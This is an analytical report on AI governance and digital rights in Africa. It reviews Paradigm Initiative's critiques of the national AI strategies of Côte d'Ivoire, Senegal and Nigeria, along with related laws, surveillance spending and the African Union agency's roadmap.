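Sani Suleiman, who wrote "Locked Out of the AI Revolution", was the lead author of a report on Africa's biometric identity systems that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, presented in November 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Africa’s digital ID ecosystem needs more transparency to protect human rights*, 49 African countries have at least one biometric system and 35 use biometrics in elections. A few mostly European companies dominate the market, and international bodies such as the World Bank pay for many national projects. Suleiman found that officials sometimes skip checks on suppliers and favour companies close to the country's leaders. At the launch, Thobekile Matimbe, a senior manager at Paradigm Initiative, said that suppliers, particularly those in smart city projects, had told the organisation's researchers they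 felt no responsibility to disclose details of their systems to civil society.

The African Digital Rights Network published a second identity report in December 2025, co-edited by Tony Roberts of the Institute of Development Studies. According to allAfrica's *Millions of Africans Locked Out of Services* (2025), the report found that biometric identity systems shut millions of people, particularly those with disabilities, out of health care, education and voting. The article quotes 'Gbenga Sesan on data breaches and the use of personal data to target critics, but does not give his role in the research.

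Researchers from the same network, including Roberts and CIPESA head Wairagala Wakabi, wrote the smart city report that the Institute of Development Studies released in March 2026. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* names no one from Paradigm Initiative. The researchers found that 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on systems such as AI-enabled cameras, mostly from Chinese companies. Nigeria had spent $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The true total is higher, since the researchers had no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the others.

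The 2026 figure for Nigeria, $470 million, is the same sum that Laibuta and colleagues give for a 2008 camera contract in Lagos and Abuja. If it refers to that contract, it is poor evidence of a recent boom in facial recognition.

The 2026 researchers found no compelling evidence that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime anywhere they looked. They also reported that Mozambique had placed cameras in areas where the political opposition is concentrated. The placement is better evidence of political use than a list of purchases, though it does not show how the police used the images.

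### Rwanda and Uganda

Six months after the surveillance report, Paradigm Initiative launched the seven-country study that praised Rwanda's AI policy and Uganda's data protection law. Laibuta's chapter, by contrast, cites an Amnesty International finding that Rwandan authorities used the Israeli spyware Pegasus to potentially target more than 3,500 activists, journalists and politicians. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei employees helped Ugandan officials break into a WhatsApp group belonging to the opposition politician Bobi Wine, which led to the arrest of Wine and dozens of his supporters.

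The law firms compared only legal texts, but even these give reason for doubt. Uganda's data protection law lets the state collect personal data when national security or a criminal investigation requires it, so it offers little protection against the kind of spying Laibuta describes. Rwanda's communications law requires companies to make their networks open to interception "notwithstanding the provisions of the Constitution".

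Laibuta also quotes interviews that other researchers conducted with Ugandans about the effects of surveillance. One interviewee said that television station owners, afraid of being watched themselves, had asked for a softer tone on air, and that "now I have to talk in parables".

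## National AI strategies in Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and Nigeria

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing and using AI. It usually has no legal force, but it influences which systems ministries buy and which laws they draft. Paradigm Initiative reviewed Senegal's and Nigeria's strategies in 2024 and Côte d'Ivoire's in 2025. It found that all three governments had promised ethical AI but had given few details of how they would protect people.

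### The meeting in Abidjan

In 2023 the consultancy Oxford Insights ranked Côte d'Ivoire 138th of 193 countries for its government's readiness to use AI. The digital ministry responded by preparing a national strategy with help from the World Bank. According to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the strategy dates from 2024 and aims to make the country a regional leader in AI by 2030.

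On 16 April 2025 Paradigm Initiative held a meeting in Abidjan about Côte d'Ivoire's AI strategy and cybercrime law. More than 30 people came, including human rights defenders, technologists, policymakers and members of women's and disability organisations. Suleiman and Sene (2025) combined the discussion with desk research in a policy brief, *Advancing Rights-Based AI Strategy in Côte d'Ivoire*. They do not separate the participants' views from their own, so readers cannot tell what the disability groups, for example, asked for, even though the brief criticises the government for neglecting these groups.

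### Five gaps in the Ivorian strategy

First, the strategy lacks a detailed human rights framework. It endorses data protection, fair algorithms and respect for human rights, but Suleiman and Sene found no plan for applying these principles or monitoring compliance. The strategy does not provide for human rights impact assessments. A ministry could therefore follow it and still buy a system that wrongly refuses people a public service.

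The second gap is in the laws the strategy relies on. Côte d'Ivoire passed its laws on data protection, cybercrime and electronic transactions in 2013, and those on consumer rights and intellectual property in 2016. The data protection law is one of eight in Africa that do not appear to regulate automated processing at all. An Ivorian rejected by a lending app may therefore lack the right a Kenyan has to demand a new decision. The country also has no dedicated body to oversee AI.

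The criticism of the cybercrime law is less convincing. Suleiman and Sene consider its offences inadequate for AI, but by their own account the law already punishes unauthorised access to a computer system, illegal interception and altering data. The offence of unauthorised access still applies when someone uses an AI program to break into a bank's computers.

The brief also criticises the strategy for paying too little attention to equity, gender and vulnerable groups. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's summary, which lists inclusion as one of the strategy's three pillars, along with investment and governance. Suleiman and Sene do not discuss the inclusion pillar, which might cover internet access and skills but not discrimination.

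The fourth gap is that the strategy has no milestones or deadlines, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government is carrying it out. The fifth is a narrow view of the rights at risk. Suleiman and Sene write that the strategy concentrates on privacy and how algorithms work, and largely overlooks free expression, non-discrimination, and consent to the use of data. Yet elsewhere in the brief they report that the strategy seeks fair algorithms to prevent discrimination. Their stronger objection is that it does not require ministries and companies to assess risks before they use a system.

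### What the brief asked for and what followed

Four of the brief's six recommendations are for the government, and the other two are for civil society to cooperate with the government and to campaign against harmful AI. The main recommendation is a human rights addendum to the strategy, which the government would write with civil society and affected communities. Because the strategy is non-binding, the addendum would be too, and people would still need a law to enforce their rights. The brief therefore also recommends a Digital Rights Act covering data protection, algorithmic accountability and discrimination.

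It called for parliament to pass that act in 2025, which left eight months at most. Paradigm Initiative had reason to know this was unrealistic, because a similar bill it supports in Nigeria first went to parliament in 2016 and was still not law.

The Ivorian government has since taken several steps to promote AI. In October 2025 it signed a loan agreement with the World Bank's International Development Association for a digital project that, according to the Government of Côte d'Ivoire, includes help to set up AI governance frameworks. By June 2026 the government was preparing a digital strategy to 2035 with AI among its priorities, according to Whitehead's *Côte d'Ivoire Unveils 2035 Digital Strategy With AI Among Seven Priority Pillars* (2026). In September the digital ministry announced a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral, according to Abidjan.net's *Signature d'un partenariat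 pour mettre l'IA au service des populations* (2026).

Later that month the government held its second national AI conference. Participants identified 77 priority uses for AI, and public and private bodies signed a pact, according to allAfrica's *Impact IA 2026* (2026). The government expected a roadmap within three weeks. The digital minister, Djibril Ouattara, promised "execution, monitoring and measurable results", according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement appelle à faire de l'IA un levier de transformation nationale* (2026).

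It is unclear whether the government has adopted any of the recommendations. These are the closest known steps:

| Recommendation | Closest known step |
|---|---|
| Human rights addendum | Project to help set up AI governance frameworks |
| Digital Rights Act in 2025 | None known |
| Public milestone tracker, with updates every six months | Minister's promise of monitoring and measurable results |
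| Permanent task force including civil society | Pact between public and private bodies |

None of these steps amounts to adopting the brief's recommendations. For example, a ministry can monitor its own projects without publishing the results. Civil society representatives attended the September conference, but the brief had asked for them to have a permanent role in overseeing AI.

### Kenya and Brazil as models

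Suleiman and Sene recommend that Côte d'Ivoire learn from Kenya's 2019 task force report, which they say explains how to build gender, inclusion and human rights assessments into the design and deployment of AI systems. But in 2024 Matimbe and colleagues, also writing for Paradigm Initiative, said Kenya had no AI-specific policy and had not codified any rules for the ethical use of AI.

The two statements are compatible because a task force only advises a government. Matimbe and colleagues list the same report among the documents Kenya could use until it had a policy. But the report is a poor example of a "proactive approach", the brief's term, if the government had still not turned it into policy five years later. The brief includes a warning to Côte d'Ivoire that a strategy without a roadmap can become a theoretical exercise, which is close to what happened in Kenya.

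The brief also says the Kenyan task force tried to reflect the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems in its report. The OECD did not publish that framework until 2022, so the task force cannot have used it, though it may have drawn on the OECD's broader 2019 AI principles.

Kenya's national AI strategy would have been a more natural comparison. The government unveiled it in March 2025, a few weeks before the Abidjan meeting, but the brief does not discuss it.

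The brief's other national example is Brazil, whose draft AI law would sort systems by the risk they pose to society and require human rights impact assessments for the most dangerous. This is more specific than anything in the Ivorian strategy as Suleiman and Sene describe it. But the law was still a draft, so there was no evidence of whether regulators could enforce it or it would protect anyone.

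### Senegal's strategy

Senegal adopted its strategy in 2023 and aims to be an African leader in AI by 2028. It plans to train 90,000 people in AI skills, support start-ups and set up a national ethics committee. Moussa Waly Sene, who later co-wrote the Ivorian brief, reviewed the strategy in the Digital Policy Digest in 2024. He found that it identified no sources of funding and had no performance indicators, and he asked the government to make someone responsible for each action.

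The criticism about funding is serious, because a plan to train 90,000 people would achieve little without money for teachers. Sene also worries that graduates will leave the country unless there are jobs for them. The training target is a measurable indicator, so he goes too far in saying that the strategy has none. The plan also sets out two waves of work over 18 months. But it seems to lack a way to measure whether AI improves health care or farming, or whether it harms anyone.

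Sene's main concern about rights is that Senegal's data protection law dates from 2008 and needs revision. He thinks the strategy's commitments to human rights remain "largely theoretical". The strategy already includes an ethics committee, which he recommends, but he wants it to be independent, to judge projects by their effect on human rights and to recommend redress.

He also wants companies to publish the models they use to make decisions about credit, jobs and public services. A rejected borrower would learn much more from this than from the general explanation a Kenyan lender might offer. Companies would object that competitors could copy their models and that applicants could learn to game them. Letting a regulator or independent auditor inspect the models instead would avoid both problems, although Senegal would need people qualified to do it.

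A new president took office in April 2024, and it is unclear how much of the previous government's plan has survived or whether any of Sene's recommendations has had an effect.

### Nigeria's draft strategy

Nigeria's government drafted its strategy at a four-day workshop in April 2024. Shorefunmi Bola-Saliu, who reviewed the draft in the same issue of the Digest, found that it paid too little attention to women, children, older people and people with disabilities. Bola-Saliu gives the example of deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos that abusers can use to humiliate women or exploit children. Victims may struggle to prove that the images are fake and to get every copy removed.

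Bola-Saliu also found weak protection for personal data and no adequate measures against algorithmic bias. The review calls for AI-specific privacy laws with clear penalties, and for compulsory fairness audits in sensitive sectors. Such audits could uncover bias that individual complainants cannot prove because they cannot see how a system treats other people.

But the review gives little detail about the draft's contents. Bola-Saliu says that the draft covers impact assessments, oversight, accountability and "AI red lines", presumably uses that the government would forbid. These seem to be the most important parts for a rights organisation, yet the review doesn't explain what the red lines are or why the proposed assessments fall short.

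### Nigeria's AI legislation

Nigeria has moved closer to binding AI rules than Côte d'Ivoire or Senegal. In December 2024 lawmakers combined several AI bills introduced since 2021, and in 2025 another bill proposed a national AI commission, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. The most advanced proposal is the government's National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill, which covers electronic transactions and public services as well as AI.

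DigiCivic (2025) welcomed the bill's AI principles, which include fairness, human oversight and "contestability" (people's ability to challenge a decision). High-risk uses, such as finance, surveillance and public services, would face closer scrutiny. Fines could reach 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of a company's annual revenue from Nigeria, according to *Nigeria set to introduce AI rules to rein in fast-growing digital platforms* (Poddar, 2026).

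These provisions address some of Bola-Saliu's concerns about bias, though nothing links them to the review. In July 2026 Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, said the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill has become law.

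### The Digital Rights and Freedom Bill

Paradigm Initiative has put much of its effort into Nigeria's Digital Rights and Freedom Bill. Both chambers of parliament passed the bill, but President Muhammadu Buhari refused to sign it in 2019. He complained that it covered too many technical subjects, according to Nigeria Communications Week's *PI Decries President Buhari's Refusal to Assent to Digital Rights Bill*. Supporters revised the bill, and a member of parliament later reintroduced it as HB 1739, according to MyJoyOnline's *Nigerian Digital Rights and Freedom Bill reintroduced*.

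The bill was still under review in November 2025, when Paradigm Initiative and two other organisations held a retreat in Lagos for members of the relevant parliamentary committees. It is unclear whether the bill has progressed since. Paradigm Initiative's *Legislators' Retreat on Strengthening Nigeria's Digital Future through Rights-Based Legislation* (2026) records an agreement to combine all pending bills on digital rights, technology and AI for a joint review. This is good evidence that the organisation has access to lawmakers, but THISDAY's account of Salisu's speech eight months later covers only the government's bill.

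Participants at the retreat also resolved to align the digital rights bill with existing laws, including the Cybercrimes Act. This could weaken the bill, which ought to correct some of that act's provisions. A year earlier, Bola-Saliu had criticised the act for vague words such as "annoyance" and "insult", which officials can use against critics, and for letting the police obtain users' data just by asking.

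The bill may also do little about AI. The *Digital Rights and Freedom Bill 2019*, an earlier version, has ten sections on rights and freedoms, including privacy, anonymity and free expression, but none of their titles mentions AI or automated decisions. The right to privacy could still apply to an AI system that misuses personal data. It is unclear whether HB 1739 adds more specific provisions.

### The white paper on online harms

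In December 2024, Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency published a white paper on a future law against online harms such as cyberbullying, hate speech and child exploitation. Paradigm Initiative's influence on this proposal is unproven. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Technology Development Agency issued White Paper* names a different organisation, Advocacy for Policy and Innovation, as the agency's partner.

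The agency invited comments from civil society before drafting the bill, so Paradigm Initiative could have contributed then. The white paper and Bola-Saliu's review both discuss protecting children, but almost any proposal on online harm would do the same.

### Comments on the African Union agency's roadmap

Paradigm Initiative has also tried to influence the advice governments receive when they write AI strategies. In February 2024, the African Union Development Agency published an AI roadmap for the continent, separate from the African Union's AI strategy. The roadmap covers skills, infrastructure, regulation, the economy, partnerships and monitoring. Matimbe and colleagues welcomed it but wanted it to do more to protect rights.

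The most useful proposal in the comments is a list of AI products that count as high-risk. Developers would have to be open about how those products work, and the products would be assessed for their effect on human rights. The comments do not include a draft list or specify who would carry out the assessments, but they give governments a starting point. A ministry with few experts could use such a list to concentrate on systems used to refuse benefits or identify suspects, rather than on tools such as spelling checkers.

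Matimbe and colleagues also want governments to hold foreign AI developers accountable, because imported systems often reflect local conditions poorly. They do not explain how a court in Dakar could enforce a ruling against a company with no office or assets in Senegal. Nigeria's e-governance bill would apply to foreign service providers, according to THISDAY, but collecting a fine from them could still be difficult. Governments would find it easier to hold the local bank or ministry responsible for any system it uses. The bank or ministry could then demand test results and compensation clauses from the foreign supplier.

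Other recommendations are affordable devices for people with disabilities, more support for women in AI, clear deadlines, and partnerships with private companies. The recommendation on partnerships cites "Locked Out of the AI Revolution".

Matimbe and colleagues make a bad error in their case for including disabled people. They write that the world has one billion people with disabilities and that 80% of them are from Africa, which would be 800 million people, more than half the continent's population. They have probably garbled a common estimate that 80% of disabled people live in developing countries. The recommendation does not depend on the figure, since designers should consider disabled users even if they are a small minority, but the error could give officials a reason to ignore the comments.

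### Local needs and imported rules

Sene warns Senegal against imposing imported technology and wants AI that suits local needs. He also presents the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a model, and the Ivorian brief relies on UNESCO, the OECD and Brazil. These positions are compatible because a country can reject a foreign farming app that performs badly on local crops and still copy a foreign rule on consent.

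However, the reviews contain little local evidence. Suleiman and Sene introduce Côte d'Ivoire as the world's top cocoa producer but never ask how AI might affect cocoa farmers. Because they do not examine any AI system in use in the country, much of their advice could apply to almost any government with a new AI strategy.

Critics can argue that imported regulation fails where institutions are weak. European rules rely on regulators who can inspect software and people who can afford to go to court. Without these, companies may fill in forms while harmful systems stay in use. Matimbe and colleagues partly concede the point when they write that African countries "often develop relatively sound policies but fail to implement them".

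Copying a law can also give officials powers without the checks that limit them elsewhere. DigiCivic says the AI chapter of Nigeria's e-governance bill follows OECD and EU standards. But Accountability Lab Nigeria and other groups asked parliament to delay the bill, saying it gives the minister and the regulator "broad and discretionary powers" without adequate checks.

African states accepted human rights duties under the African Charter and their own constitutions long before they wrote AI strategies, so these rights did not come from foreign AI laws. The duties still apply when a regulator is short of staff. Foreign laws mainly supply methods, such as risk categories and impact assessments, and a government can choose the ones it has the capacity to use.

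This reply works better for some recommendations than for others. Nigeria would need auditors for the fairness checks that Bola-Saliu proposes, and Senegal would need experts to interpret the models that Sene wants companies to publish. Requiring ministries to publish an impact assessment before buying a high-risk system would take less expertise. The assessment might be poor, but a journalist or judge could see whether it existed. Kenya's High Court ruled against Worldcoin partly on that basis, without examining any software.

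Côte d'Ivoire's government could start by publishing the ministry responsible, the deadline and any risk assessment for each of its 77 priority uses. This would also provide most of the public tracker that Paradigm Initiative requested.
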